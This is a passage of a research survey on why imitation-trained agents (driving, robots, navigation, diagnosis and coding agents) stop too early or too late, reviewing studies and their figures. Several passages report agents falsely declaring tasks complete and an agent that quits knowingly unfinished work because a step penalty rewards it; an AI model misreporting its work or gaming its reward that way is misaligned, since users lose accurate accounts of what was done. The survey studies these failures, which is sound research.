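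In *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Żołna, Saharia and colleagues (2020) avoid the bias by giving the reward only at the last step of an attempt. They also propose a "Done Detector", a discriminator that learns to tell complete expert demonstrations from ones cut off before the end. It also receives the instruction, so it can learn what completing that instruction involves. But its training data contain no attempts that look finished but aren't, so it could learn a stop cue instead of the success criterion, just as a cloned policy can.

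Reinforcement learning can also lead to a shortcut, even when the reward is correct. In the video game CoinRun, the agent must avoid obstacles and collect a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes agents trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents could still navigate the level but often went past the coin to the end. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicates this result and finds that modest variety in the coin's position prevents it. Agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to collect it wherever it appeared. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a later method that also led to the correct goal by continuing to train, without reward, on levels where the coin had been moved. When two goals fit the training equally well, an agent can learn the wrong one even without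 demonstrations to copy.

### Robot arms that follow the scene instead of the instruction

Recent robot policies, called vision-language-action models, build on models already trained on images and text. They take camera images and an instruction and output movements. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) reviews evidence that these movements often depend on the scene and very little on the instruction. If each task in the training data has its own table, camera position or set of objects, the model can identify the task from the image alone. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) studies this lack of variety within and across datasets. More data helps only if it breaks the link between scene and task, for instance by showing several tasks in the same scene.

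*DERAIL* (2026), which is unrelated to the benchmark of the same name, tests what happens when the instruction changes while the robot is moving, such as when a user asks for the blue block as the robot reaches for the red one. On one set of tasks, the policy $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded 90.0% of the time when the instruction changed after 10 steps and 34.4% when it changed after 25. The arm was usually closer to the original object when the change came later. Some robots completed the old task, while others drifted part of the way towards it.

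The researchers also replaced the instructions with "remain still". The policies often kept making recognisable movements and still completed some of the tasks. When the researchers replaced the camera images with a constant average image, success fell almost to zero. They then trained a policy on "remain still" and gave it this instruction partway through a task. It often failed to stop, especially when the gripper was already close to an object, and went on to grasp it.

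The researchers suggest that this behaviour comes from the demonstrations. The expert almost always picks up an object once the gripper is near it, so the demonstrations contain few examples of an arm approaching an object and then leaving it alone. Adding "remain still" to the set of instructions did not reliably prevent the behaviour.

Their remedy needs no further training. At each step, the same policy predicts one movement for the new instruction and one for the task that seems to be interfering. The program then amplifies the difference between them and adds it to the new prediction. Suppose the policy would move the arm 5 cm to the left for the old task and 4 cm to the left for the new one. The new instruction has shifted the movement 1 cm to the right. If the program multiplies this shift by six, the arm moves 2 cm to the right. In one group of tests, this method raised the success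 rate of $\pi_{0.5}$ from 5.8% to 54.6%. When the instruction changed latest, the success rate was only 14.2%.

Removing the misleading input can also help. *When Listening Becomes Easier* describes a method that hides the robot's wrist-camera image while the gripper is closed. Hiding an input permanently is riskier, because another task may need it.

### How far the comparison holds for language agents

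The cases differ in what the policy should have responded to and in whether it can still recover from a mistake.

| Case | Misleading signal | What should decide the action | Can the agent correct the error later? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car with a brake light | The light is on | Something ahead requires braking | Yes, until the car hits something |
| Car that does not restart | The car has been standing still | The way is clear | Yes, but waiting preserves the signal |
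| Adversarial imitation | The sign of the learned reward | Whether the expert would end the attempt | Only if the attempt is still running |
| CoinRun | The end of the level | The position of the coin | Yes, until the attempt ends |
| Robot arm | The gripper is near an object | The current instruction | Often, unless it has disturbed the scene |
| Language agent | A confirmation page or closing phrase | The success criterion | Not after the stop action |

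A language agent's own statements, such as "I have changed the address", closely resemble the brake light. In a demonstration, both result from the expert's actions, and a student that treats such a statement as a cue can be misled by its own text.

The Hopper experiment also strengthens the case against judging agents by their accuracy on recorded steps. The clone with the larger imitation error performed better, even though Hopper, unlike the web tasks on which the ranking of MindAct and GPT-4 reversed, did not change between the demonstrations and the test.

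Copying the previous action does not explain premature termination, because a stop action ends the attempt and so an agent never has a previous stop action to repeat. A language agent that only copied itself would click the same button or run the same command until it reached the interaction limit. The copycat problem is therefore a better model for over-persistence, especially for agents that repeat earlier steps without justification.

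An agent could still stop early if it learned to link two different actions. Suppose that in every demonstration the expert clicks "Save" once and then stops. The rule "stop after clicking Save" fits all the demonstrations. If a later task requires changes to two forms, an agent that follows this rule stops after saving the first. The agent still relies on its previous action, but it has learned which action comes next instead of learning to repeat the same one.

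The remedies are also harder to apply to language agents. Researchers working on driving and simulated robots knew which signal to remove, but a language agent's history contains many possible cues, often in the same sentence as information the agent needs. If the step number were hidden, an agent could still estimate it from the length of the history, just as hiding the speedometer did not prevent cars from standing still. Removing the whole history would delete the agent's record of its work.

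Cloned language agents have no learned reward, so the bias that EarlyTerm detects can't arise in them. It could return in a different form when developers use reinforcement learning with a penalty for every step. Suppose that completing a task gives a reward of 1, each step subtracts 0.1, and stopping with the work undone gives 0. An agent with 15 steps of work left would end with −0.5 if it finished the task, so its best choice is to stop immediately. The agent might do this even if it correctly identifies the task as unfinished. More varied demonstrations would not correct its behaviour, because stopping early gives a higher reward.

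## Comparison with navigation: reaching the goal without stopping there

Unlike most driving and robot policies, an agent that follows written directions through a building must declare that it has arrived. This makes navigation the closest older parallel to a language agent's stop action. Stopping errors are also easiest to measure in navigation, because the experimenter knows how far the agent was from the goal at every step.

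### The Room-to-Room task

*Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Anderson, Wu and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Room-to-Room task, which is still a standard benchmark. The agent moves between panoramic photographs taken about 2.25 m apart in 90 real buildings. One instruction is to go upstairs, past a piano and through an archway, and wait by some moose antlers. The dataset has 21,567 instructions for 7,189 paths, which average 10 m.

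An attempt ends when the agent takes the stop action. It succeeds if the agent is then less than 3 m from the goal, measured along the shortest walkable route. This allows an error of about one viewpoint. Every path is at least 5 m long, so an agent that stops immediately always fails.

Anderson and colleagues required agents to stop at the goal because they consider stopping part of the task. Stopping in the right place shows that the agent has understood the instruction, and it frees the agent to do something else there. Other navigation research at the time didn't train agents to stop, so to separate recognising the goal from finding the way, they also scored each attempt under oracle stopping, as if the agent had stopped at the point on its path closest to the goal.

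The table gives results for buildings the agents had not seen in training. The last column divides the first by the second.

| | Stopped within 3 m of the goal | Came within 3 m at some point | Share of those that stopped there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random direction, then five moves | 16.3% | 22.0% | 74% |
| Behaviour cloning | 19.6% | 29.1% | 67% |
| Training on the agent's own paths | 21.8% | 28.4% | 77% |
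| People (in other buildings) | 86.4% | 90.2% | 96% |

The agent in the third row learned through a form of DAgger, with the shortest path to the goal as the expert. When it reached a goal in an unseen building, it was more likely than the cloned agent to stop there. In the training buildings, the two agents' stopping rates were about equal, at 73% and 74%.

The random agent ignores both the instruction and the images. It does well for such a simple agent because every path in the dataset takes four to six moves. When it came near the goal, it ended there about as often as the trained agents did. The comparison is rough because the agents reached the goal on different tasks, but it suggests that the number of moves was a useful cue for when to stop in this dataset.

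### Walking past the goal

*Learning to Stop* (Xiang, Wang and Wang, 2020) studied navigation through street photographs of New York. Earlier agents treated stopping as one action among several. This agent instead has two separate outputs, one for whether to stop at each step and one for which direction to take at intersections. Both were trained by behaviour cloning, but the expert's stops had an extra weight $\lambda$ in the loss because each demonstration contains only one. This multiplies the odds of stopping by $\lambda$. If the expert stopped after 10% of the histories that look alike to the agent, the odds are 1 to 9. A weight of 5 would raise them to 5 to 9, or a probability of 36%.

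With this design, the agent completed 19.48% of the development tasks, compared with 15.33% for the same agent with a single output for all actions. Without the extra weight, completion fell to 12.65%. Xiang and colleagues explain that the agent then prefers to continue because continuing is far more common in the data. An imitation-trained agent that is unsure whether it has arrived may therefore keep walking, an error of over-persistence rather than premature termination.

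They also tested the agent with an oracle making one of its two decisions, which way to go or when to stop. When the oracle chose the directions, the agent completed 30.63% of the tasks, so on the right path it stopped in the right place about 30% of the time. When the agent chose its own directions and the oracle stopped it at the goal, it completed 61.04%, so stopping was the bigger problem.

Some errors look like responses to a stop cue. In one task, the instruction was to stop slightly past a parking pay station, but the older, single-output agent stopped as soon as it reached the pay station.

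*Mind the Gap* (Zhao, Qi and Wu, 2023) compared how often four leading methods reached the goal with how often they stopped there. The difference was 7 to 9 percentage points on Room-to-Room and 2.9 to 4.4 points on REVERIE, a task with shorter instructions for finding an object in another room.

Zhao and colleagues then trained a second network to look at the whole path after the attempt and pick the viewpoint that best matched the instruction. This raised success in unseen Room-to-Room buildings by 2 to 4 points. One method, for example, had passed the goal in 81% of attempts but succeeded in only 72%. The second network raised its success to 75%, recovering less than half of the difference.

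These differences don't measure premature termination. An agent that stops halfway never passes the goal, so its attempt counts as a failure under both scores. To detect such stops, the oracle must also make the agent continue when it tries to stop early.

### Stopping short of the goal

*AlphaNav* (Ul Karim, Tabassum and colleagues, 2026) ran this test on a small navigation model with 2 billion parameters. The agent worked in a version of Room-to-Room where it moved forward 0.25 m at a time, turned in steps of 15° and could take up to 500 actions. The model first learned to imitate reference routes, then practised on training tasks while a program labelled every position it reached with the correct direction, as in DAgger. The navigation training involved no reinforcement learning.

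The model estimates a separate stop probability before each movement. The training label is "stop" within 2 m of the goal and "continue" everywhere else, which is close to the success criterion. The agent also practised on its own mistakes as well as on expert routes, but it still stopped too early in about a third of its attempts. The table gives results on 1,839 tasks in unseen buildings, averaged over three training runs.

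| How the attempt ended | Share of attempts |
|---|---|
| Stopped within 3 m of the goal | 53.3% |
| Stopped without having come within 3 m | 34.0% |
| Came within 3 m, but stopped elsewhere | 8.5% |
| Came within 3 m, but never stopped | 0.4% |
| Neither came within 3 m nor stopped | 3.8% |

For one of the three models, Ul Karim and colleagues replaced the learned stop decision with an oracle that ended the attempt only when the agent was within 1.5 m of the goal. Success rose from 53.6% to 72.5%. With the learned stop decision, the model came within 3 m of the goal in 62.2% of attempts. So in at least 10.3% of attempts, the agent terminated prematurely and would have reached the goal if it had continued.

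Many of the other early stops probably resulted from agents losing their way, since removing the stop didn't get them to the goal. Ul Karim and colleagues separated navigation errors from stopping errors by also giving the same model a perfect route.

| | Agent's own stop decision | Oracle stop |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent's own route** | 53.6% | 72.5% |
| **Oracle route** | 84.6% | 99.7% |

Unlike the street agent, this model lost more points to route errors than to stop errors. But even on a perfect route, its own stop decision lowered its score by about 15 percentage points.

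### Better calibration did not produce better stops

An agent's stop probabilities are calibrated if they match how often it is at the goal. For example, when a calibrated agent assigns a stop probability of 80%, it should be at the goal 80% of the time. The compact model was badly overconfident when it stopped. Its average stop probability at those moments was 95.5%, but it was within 2 m of the goal only 45.4% of the time.

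The usual summary is the expected calibration error. It sorts the $N$ decisions into groups by their predicted probability and averages the mismatch:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{average prediction}_b - \text{observed rate}_b\,\bigr|,$$

where $n_b$ is the number of decisions in group $b$. The three models together had an error of 0.076. This looks small because about 70% of the decisions had a stop probability below 1%, and nearly all of these came far from the goal. At the stops themselves, the mismatch was about 0.50. A low average error can therefore hide poor calibration at the one decision that ends the attempt.

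Ul Karim and colleagues tried a training method aimed at the stop decision. It gave less weight in the loss to decisions the model already got right, let the model control more of its practice attempts, and started half of those attempts in a random direction. The calibration error fell from 0.070 to 0.034, but success stayed about the same, at 53.2% compared with 53.6%, and the agent still stopped more than 5 m from the goal in about a third of its attempts.

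An agent can become better calibrated without getting any better at telling the goal from other places. Suppose an agent passes five doorways that look the same to it, and one of them is the goal. An overconfident agent might give each doorway a 90% chance of being the goal, while a calibrated one would give each 20%. The calibrated agent judges its uncertainty more accurately, but it still can't tell which doorway is the goal.

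The model became slightly better at separating moments near the goal from the rest, with its AUROC rising from 0.89 to 0.91. But an agent makes many decisions per attempt, and a single high score in the wrong place ends the attempt.

Changing the stop threshold didn't help much either. The original recipe used a threshold of 0.9. Across the three models, thresholds from 0.6 to 0.9 gave success rates between 51.6% and 53.3%, and a threshold of 0.3 gave 48.5%. Choosing the best threshold at or below 0.9 for each attempt in hindsight would have raised success to only 61.5%. The agent needed better evidence about where it was, or to make better use of the evidence it had.

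The same may apply to language agents that estimate whether their work is done. An accurate estimate would help a user decide which results to check, but it wouldn't necessarily lead the agent to finish more tasks.

### A general model that rarely stopped

General models can make the opposite mistake. *How Far Can GPT-6-Astra Go?* (Dai, Wu and Zhu, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 50 tasks of the same kind, without any navigation training. Separate calls to the model planned the task, assessed progress, proposed actions and judged whether the agent had arrived. A surrounding program chose what information each call received, restricted some movements and checked every proposed stop before accepting it. Each attempt could take up to 100 actions.

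| | Within 3 m of the goal at the end | Farther away | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program accepted a stop | 18 | 3 | 21 |
| Reached the step limit | 8 | 21 | 29 |

GPT-6 Astra's three wrong stops were 3.04, 3.37 and 4.07 m from the goal, so at least one was barely a failure. The compact model, by contrast, stopped more than 5 m away in 32.4% of its attempts. GPT-6 Astra more often failed by never stopping. In one attempt, it ran out of steps 0.68 m from the goal, and its last decision was to move forward.

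The published success rate of 52% includes the eight attempts that reached the step limit near the goal. Under the original Room-to-Room rule, which requires the agent to choose to stop, the rate would be 36%.

These figures measure the model and the surrounding program together. The program may have blocked some early stops, and the limit of 100 actions was tight for an agent that spent more than half of them turning. In one attempt, the model correctly noted that it had not yet gone through a doorway, but the program's safety restrictions kept it from moving forward. Dai and colleagues ran each task only once, so they can't say how much the results would vary.

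General models sometimes stop too early, as Claude Sonnet 4's many false reports of success in VIGIL show. Whether a model without navigation training stops too early or too late seems to depend on the model, the program around it and the task.

### Do navigation agents count their steps?

In Newman and colleagues' bracket experiments, learning to predict the end of a sequence led networks to track position. Navigation agents could do something similar. The Room-to-Room paths encourage this because their lengths vary so little. Xiang and colleagues gave their agent the step number as an input to the stop decision, but they didn't test the agent without it.

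The compact model's errors are also consistent with counting. Its rate of stopping more than 5 m from the goal rose with the number of decisions it had made. In one training run, it was 9 percentage points higher at the tenth to twelfth decisions than at the first three. But the rate could also rise because an agent that has travelled further has had more chances to get lost or to reach a place that resembles the goal.

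When Ul Karim and colleagues trained an earlier version of the model with a shortened visual memory, the share of attempts that stopped more than 5 m from the goal rose from 44.5% to 49.3%. They take this to suggest that such stops depend on more than elapsed time. However, they trained each version only once, so part of the difference could be due to chance.

In *Behavioral Analysis of Vision-and-Language Navigation Agents*, Yang, Majumdar and Lee (2023) test this more directly. They used Room-Across-Room, a dataset with longer and more varied paths, whose annotations record where along the path a person was while describing each part of it. With these annotations, they cut a path and its instruction at matching points, forced the agent along the shortened path, and measured the probability that it stopped at the end.

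The experiment compared three versions of the instruction at each endpoint. The first ended there. The second added an explicit statement such as "This is your destination." The third also included the directions for the next move, so the agent should have continued. The agent had taken the same number of steps and seen the same images in all three cases, so only the instruction could change its decision.

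HAMT, the main agent tested, stopped with an average probability of 0.65 when the instruction ended and 0.72 when it explicitly named the destination. These endings raised the stop probability by 0.36 compared with the version that asked for another move. The probability stayed fairly constant across all path lengths. This is good evidence against a pure step-count rule, because an agent that only counted steps would have responded to path length and ignored the instruction.

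The result was less uniform for a second agent, EnvDrop with image features from a model called CLIP. Its stop probability was steady up to about 16 steps but fell on paths of 16 to 20 steps, regardless of the instruction. A third agent with the same design but different image features showed no such fall.

HAMT also sometimes stopped when it should have continued. When the instruction ended with a direction, such as turning left and walking forward, it gave stopping a probability of about 19%. This rose to 37% when the instruction ended with walking towards a named object. HAMT was much better at following directions than at finding objects, so it may have stopped partly because it failed to identify which way to go. The CLIP agent failed to follow instructions to turn around, and stopped about 58% of the time after receiving them.

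Three features of the study limit what we can conclude from it about cloned agents. HAMT's training combined imitation with reinforcement learning. The forced path kept the agent from getting lost, and many wrong stops happen when an agent is lost. Path lengths in Room-Across-Room vary enough to make counting moves a poor rule for when to stop, but an agent trained only on paths of four to six moves might still rely on it. HAMT could also have used a different shortcut, such as stopping once it had matched every part of the instruction to something it had seen, whether or not the matches were correct.

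### What a known goal position makes possible

Because the goal has coordinates, a program can label any position an agent reaches, including positions no expert would visit. The label specifies whether to stop there and, if not, which way to go. A developer of an office agent usually has no such program, so someone would have to examine each half-finished document or account and decide what remained to be done.

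Distance also measures how large an error is. A stop 3.04 m from the goal is almost right, while one 10 m away suggests that the agent was lost. By contrast, a script that checks whether an order exists would return the same failure whether the agent filled in every field but did not submit the form or opened the wrong shop.

Some tool-using tasks would still allow oracle stopping. In the task of changing a delivery address, the evaluator could check the shop's records after every action, block any stop before the address changed, and end the attempt once it had. Comparing the success rate under this rule with the ordinary success rate would separate stopping errors from an inability to do the task. This wouldn't work directly for a question where giving the answer is the stop action, or for a research report that no script can grade.

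The results would also need to be compared with those of an agent that acts at random. Under oracle stopping, even the random Room-to-Room agent's success rate rises from 16.3% to 22.0%, because it sometimes passes through the goal by accident. Wandering in a simulator does no harm, but an office agent that can't stop might place the same order twice, so the evaluator would need to check for unwanted changes as well as the intended one.

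## Training and checking methods tested against early stopping

An agent may stop early because its demonstrations never distinguished success from the usual signs of success. In that case, adding examples that distinguish them should help it stop at the right time. If it instead stops early because it has reached a situation that no demonstration covered, training it on its own attempts should help more. Researchers have tried both methods, which also tests the two explanations. But most of these researchers measured only how many tasks the agents completed, which can increase without the agents getting better at stopping.

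### Pairs of conversations that differ in one answer

In *CaRT*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to decide when a simulated doctor has asked enough questions to make a diagnosis. The project page gives an example in which stopping too early and stopping too late both lead to the wrong diagnosis. A patient reports chest pain, trouble breathing, nausea and tingling arms, and a doctor who stopped there would wrongly diagnose a heart attack. The doctor then asks about stress, and the patient describes episodes of a racing heart and a fear of dying, which point to the correct diagnosis, a panic attack. If the doctor keeps asking questions, the patient mentions that their father had a heart attack at 50, and the diagnosis becomes wrong again.

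To build the training data, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o simulate doctor-patient conversations for 1,233 diagnosis problems. At every point in each conversation, they measured how often another model, Llama 3.1 8B, could give the right diagnosis from what the patient had said so far. If a single patient's answer raised this success rate by at least 50%, they used a conversation ending with that answer as an example of when to stop.

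For each of these examples, Liu and colleagues made a second version as an example of when to continue. They changed only the last question and answer, choosing a replacement that left the success rate below 30%. In the panic attack case, the replacement question asks about respiratory disease in the family, and the patient says there is none. They also had GPT-4o write an explanation for each decision, then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on the pairs and their explanations.

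Each pair contains one conversation in which the agent should stop and one in which it should continue even though the usual cues for stopping are present. Ordinary demonstrations lack the second kind. Both conversations have the same number of questions, so a model that decides by length alone would make the same choice in both and get exactly one right.

Liu and colleagues compared this model with a plain clone trained on equal numbers of stop and continue decisions, sampled uniformly from the conversations. They plotted how often each model chose to stop during three example conversations. The untrained model rarely stopped. The plain clone stopped more and more often as a conversation got longer, whatever the patient had said. The stopping rate of the model trained on pairs rose sharply at the answers that made the diagnosis possible.

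Of the results in these studies, this one comes closest to showing that imitating stop decisions can teach a model to use length as a cue. But the sample was only three conversations, and the plain clone learned from separately labelled decisions rather than recordings of complete tasks. Length is also a reasonable cue up to a point, because longer conversations usually contain more information.

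To check whether a model's results depended on more than conversation length, Liu and colleagues compared each model with a rule that ends every conversation after that model's average number of questions. On 100 held-out problems, the untrained model and the plain clone did about as well as the rule, and the model trained on pairs did better. On 200 dermatology problems, which were unlike the training data, the untrained model and the plain clone did worse than the rule. The model trained on pairs still did better, but by less.

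Another test used 102 conversations made up of originals and their altered versions. A model that relied only on length would get 50% right.

| | Correct decisions to stop or continue |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 56.7% |
| Trained on pairs, without explanations | 84.9% |
| Trained on pairs, with explanations | 66.3% |

The test did not include the plain clone, so it doesn't show directly how much that model relied on length. The explanations also made decisions worse in this test, although they helped in the main experiment. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model without explanations may have overfitted to examples of this kind. To support this, they trained a simple classifier on each model's internal states, and it was right more often for the model with explanations (77.4% against 64.5%). But they tested on only about 31 conversations, so the difference is four conversations.

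Across the diagnosis experiments, most of the improvement came from the pairs and a smaller part from the explanations. Having the full model also estimate its confidence in a diagnosis before deciding made no significant difference.

Besides success, Liu and colleagues measured how often a model stopped at the first answer that made the diagnosis possible. The model trained on pairs did so most often. But stopping too early and stopping too late count as the same error in this measure, so it doesn't show how many premature stops the pairs prevented. Further training by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct decision to stop or continue, led to longer conversations.

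A repeat of the experiment used mathematics problems, with the model deciding after each block of reasoning whether to give its answer. On problems from the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, training on pairs raised the success rate and shortened the reasoning. These pairs provide less evidence about the length cue, because the example of when to continue is an earlier part of the same solution. It is therefore always the shorter of the two, and a model could tell them apart by length.

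In both experiments, the model only had to choose between stopping and continuing. In the medical tasks, one model asked the questions and another made the diagnosis. An agent that changes a delivery address must also work out what to do next, so a developer building such pairs for it would need an expert or a program to supply the right action.

### Teachers that inspect more before they act

A strong teacher can skip checks that a weaker student needs, and a student that copies it will skip them too. *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) reports results consistent with this. Four models solved the same 8,100 command-line tasks, and students were trained on each model's successful trajectories. Of the four, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest on Terminal-Bench 2.0, at 69.4%, and DeepSeek-V3.2 scored lowest, at 39.3%. But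 Qwen3-32B reached 20.6% after training on DeepSeek's trajectories and only 15.4% after training on Claude's.

Claude averaged 3.8 turns per task and DeepSeek 7.3. DeepSeek looked at files and folders more often before changing anything. Yang, Tao and colleagues measured this as the share of commands that followed an earlier look at a related file or folder, such as running a script after reading it. The share was 2.5% for Claude and 13.4% for DeepSeek.

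They then told Claude to inspect the environment as thoroughly as possible and to edit only after verifying the files and folders. With these instructions, the share rose to 6.6%, and a student trained on the new trajectories scored 19.5% instead of 15.4%. Claude's own success rate on about 15,000 training tasks rose from 88.7% to 95.4%.

Longer trajectories alone didn't help. Yang, Tao and colleagues trained one student on the longest of several successful DeepSeek attempts at the same tasks, and another on the shortest. The student trained on the longest attempts scored slightly lower (12.7% against 13.9%).

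Another experiment tested whether students need to practise inspecting or only to see the results. The researchers excluded DeepSeek's pure inspection turns from the training loss but left them in the history, so the student could still read what the teacher had found. The 32B student's score fell from 20.6% to 13.8%, though part of the fall may reflect less training, because the change also removed about 40% of the turns the student learned from. In a fairer comparison that excluded equal numbers of turns, the score fell to about 17% when the excluded inspections were related to a later action and to 19.7% when they were unrelated. Students therefore seem to learn the habit of inspecting by imitating it.

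None of these experiments measured when the students stopped, and the instructions to Claude covered inspection before an edit, not a final check. The inspection measure also misses final checks, because testing the work after the last edit doesn't raise an agent's score unless another command follows the test. The students may have improved by editing the right files, without becoming more careful about stopping.

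Failed trajectories were also useful. Qwen3-32B scored 16.1% after training on 2,500 failed DeepSeek attempts, slightly more than after training on 8,100 successful Claude attempts. Some of the failed attempts presumably ended in false claims of completion. The student could learn useful behavior from these attempts and still copy the false claims, which a success rate alone would not show.

### DAgger for language agents

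DAgger, in which an expert corrects the student's own attempts, is meant to reduce covariate shift, the gap between the situations in the demonstrations and those the student reaches. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, adapted it to agents that repair software. Each round of training works as follows:

1. At every turn, the program asks the teacher what it would do next and records the answer.
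2. With probability $\beta$, the program carries out the teacher's action. Otherwise, it carries out the student's.
3. The attempt continues until one of them ends it or it reaches the interaction limit.
4. The student trains on the recorded teacher actions, including those at turns where the student acted.
5. The next round uses a smaller $\beta$, so the student controls more of each attempt.

In early rounds, the teacher makes most of the decisions, which keeps the attempt on a useful path. Later, the student sees more of the situations it will meet when acting alone.

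If the student tries to stop too early, the program records the teacher's correction whether it carries out the student's action or the teacher's. But the attempt can continue and produce more examples only if the program carries out the teacher's action.

Li and colleagues trained 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models with a 30-billion-parameter teacher and tested them on 466 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Besides DAgger, they tried a version in which the student acts alone up to a certain turn and the teacher does the rest. The table shows the results for the smaller model. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates, assuming the agent submitted every task it solved.

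| Training method | Submitted a solution | Solved the task | Share of submissions that were right | Wrong submissions as a share of all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.1% | 11.2% | 21% | 41% |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.4% | 11.6% | 22% | 42% |
| Cloning | 97.6% | 22.9% | 23% | 75% |
| On-policy distillation | 98.5% | 23.4% | 24% | 75% |
| Student first, then teacher | 97.2% | 24.5% | 25% | 73% |
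| DAgger | 97.9% | 27.3% | 28% | 71% |

Cloning taught the agent to submit almost every time, but its submissions were hardly more likely to be correct than before. The untrained agent mostly failed to submit because it ran out of turns or context. After cloning, it submitted a wrong solution instead much more often. DAgger raised the share of correct submissions, but only to 28%.

Not all of these wrong submissions were premature stops. Some agents had edited the wrong file, and others may have been unable to make further progress. Cloning also led the agent to submit on many tasks that it had previously failed to finish. If those tasks were harder than average, the nearly constant share of correct submissions could hide some improvement.

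Judging by the failure categories, DAgger did not make the agent continue for too long more often. Repetitive loops fell from about 8% of all tasks before training to about 0.5% after DAgger. Loops did make up a larger share of the attempts without a submission (22.7%, up from 16.0%), but far fewer attempts ended that way.

Li and colleagues also measured how far the student's choice of words differed from the teacher's in histories the student had produced. As training went on, the difference shrank and then grew again with cloning, but stayed small with DAgger. This supports their view that DAgger reduces covariate shift. However, the measure averages over everything the agent writes, and the stop is only a tiny part of that.

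### Letting the teacher finish an attempt

Lauffer's *Training Robust Multi-Turn LM Agents with On-Policy Expert Corrections* describes practical drawbacks of using DAgger for language agents. Asking the teacher for an action at every turn takes a lot of computing. If the program records only single corrections, it also has no complete teacher attempt whose result it can test.

*Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, 2025) proposes a method in which a student model begins a task and a teacher model takes over partway through and finishes it. The method discards attempts that fail the task's tests and trains the student on only the teacher's part of the rest. Lauffer reports that performance got worse when the student also trained on its own part.

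The researchers tested 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter models on software repair. At both sizes, models trained on these corrected attempts solved more tasks than models trained on full teacher demonstrations, and a mixture of the two worked best. Training on attempts the student made alone often reduced performance, even when those attempts had passed every test. Lauffer explains that a successful attempt can still contain bad habits, such as reading files unnecessarily or repeating actions. In every experiment, the researchers had to filter out attempts with repeated actions or long runs of file reading to keep training stable.

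Training only on successful attempts doesn't prevent a student model from learning over-persistence, because an attempt can go on much longer than it should and still pass the tests. The reported results cover overall success but not how often the agents stopped early.

The method may also miss the most useful corrections. If the program is set to bring in the teacher at turn 10 and the student falsely declares success at turn 6, the teacher never acts. The attempt fails the tests and is left out of the data. To correct false stops, the program would have to bring in the teacher whenever the student tries to end an attempt.

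Ishmam and Marino compared their own method on web tasks with a teacher takeover, in which the teacher took control at the student's first mistake and finished the task. In their method, the teacher only rewrote the student's steps from that mistake onwards, and could also replace a false claim of success at the end of the attempt.

They then sorted 309 test attempts for each method by outcome. For Qwen3.5-4B, the takeover led to the fewest unsupported answers (27), but 36.6% of its attempts got stuck in loops, about twice the rate for a clone trained on the teacher's full responses. In this case, the takeover may have reduced one kind of early stop while increasing over-persistence. The clone also completed slightly more tasks (29.8% against 25.6%).

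With the rewritten steps, only about 8.7% of attempts ended in loops, and success rose to 41.1%. One reason could be that a failed attempt often contains the loop, so the teacher's corrections show the student how to leave it. After a takeover, the teacher avoids the loop, so the student never sees how to escape one. However, the ranking varied between models, and for Gemma 4 E4B the takeover beat the clone by about five percentage points.

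### Teaching agents to check their own solutions

Agents may stop early because they don't check their work, or because they check it and miss the errors. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) separated these cases for ten models on the 89 tasks of TerminalBench 2.1. For each attempt, three language model judges located the moment when the agent first had a complete solution. The researchers then replayed the agent's commands up to that moment in a fresh environment and ran the benchmark's official tests to learn whether the solution was already right when the agent began to check it.

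In one attempt, an agent completed a mathematical proof and ran it through a proof checker, which reported an error in the first part. The agent fixed that part, ran the check again without errors and stopped. The official tests would have rejected the first version, and the agent was right to stop when it did.

On average, the agents ran some check on 99.5% of their complete solutions, but they found a problem in only 61.4% of the wrong ones and repaired only 49.4% of the errors they found. At roughly the average rates, about 32 of every 100 first solutions are right and 68 are wrong. The agent's checks find no problem in about 29 of the right solutions and 26 of the wrong ones, so an agent that stops after a clean check is right only slightly more than half the time.

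Agents in this study checked their finished solutions nearly every time, although nothing in the agent program told them to. Their checks were too weak, but many remedies assume, without testing it, that agents need to check more often. Stronger models did not catch a larger share of their own errors. GPT-5.5 found 49.6% of its own errors and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B found 69.8%, perhaps because a stronger model's errors are harder to see. But GPT-5.5 repaired three quarters of the errors it found, while Qwen3.5-9B repaired less than a quarter.

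Luo and colleagues then tried to teach better checking. The student works on a task until it has a complete solution. At that moment, a stronger teacher takes over in the same environment, with instructions to check the solution, repair any faults and check again. The official tests decide which attempts to keep. Before training, the researchers delete the instructions to the teacher, so that the student learns to check without them. If the teacher takes over at step $t_c$ and the attempt ends after $T$ steps, the loss is

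$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=t_c}^{T-1}\log \pi_\theta\bigl(a_t^{\text{teacher}} \mid c_t\bigr)\right],$$

where $c_t$ is the whole history up to that step, including the student's part. The student reads its own earlier actions but does not train on them. Some of its solutions are already right, and these teach it to stop after a suitable check. The wrong ones teach it to continue although it has something that looks finished. Because the official tests must pass at the end, every stop in the training data is correct by the benchmark's own standard.

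The comparison method, full distillation, trained the student on complete trajectories from the same teacher. Both methods used the same tasks and the same number of attempts, about 7,500 per model. The table gives success rates averaged over three runs.

| | TerminalBench 2.1 | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, untrained | 26.6% | 62.0% |
| Full distillation | 27.7% | 36.1% |
| Teacher continues from the student's solution | 36.3% | 59.8% |
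| Qwen3.5-27B, untrained | 46.4% | 70.5% |
| Full distillation | 55.1% | 64.1% |
| Teacher continues from the student's solution | 63.3% | 72.7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, untrained | 38.2% | 65.7% |
| Full distillation | 45.3% | 53.5% |
| Teacher continues from the student's solution | 49.8% | 70.0% |

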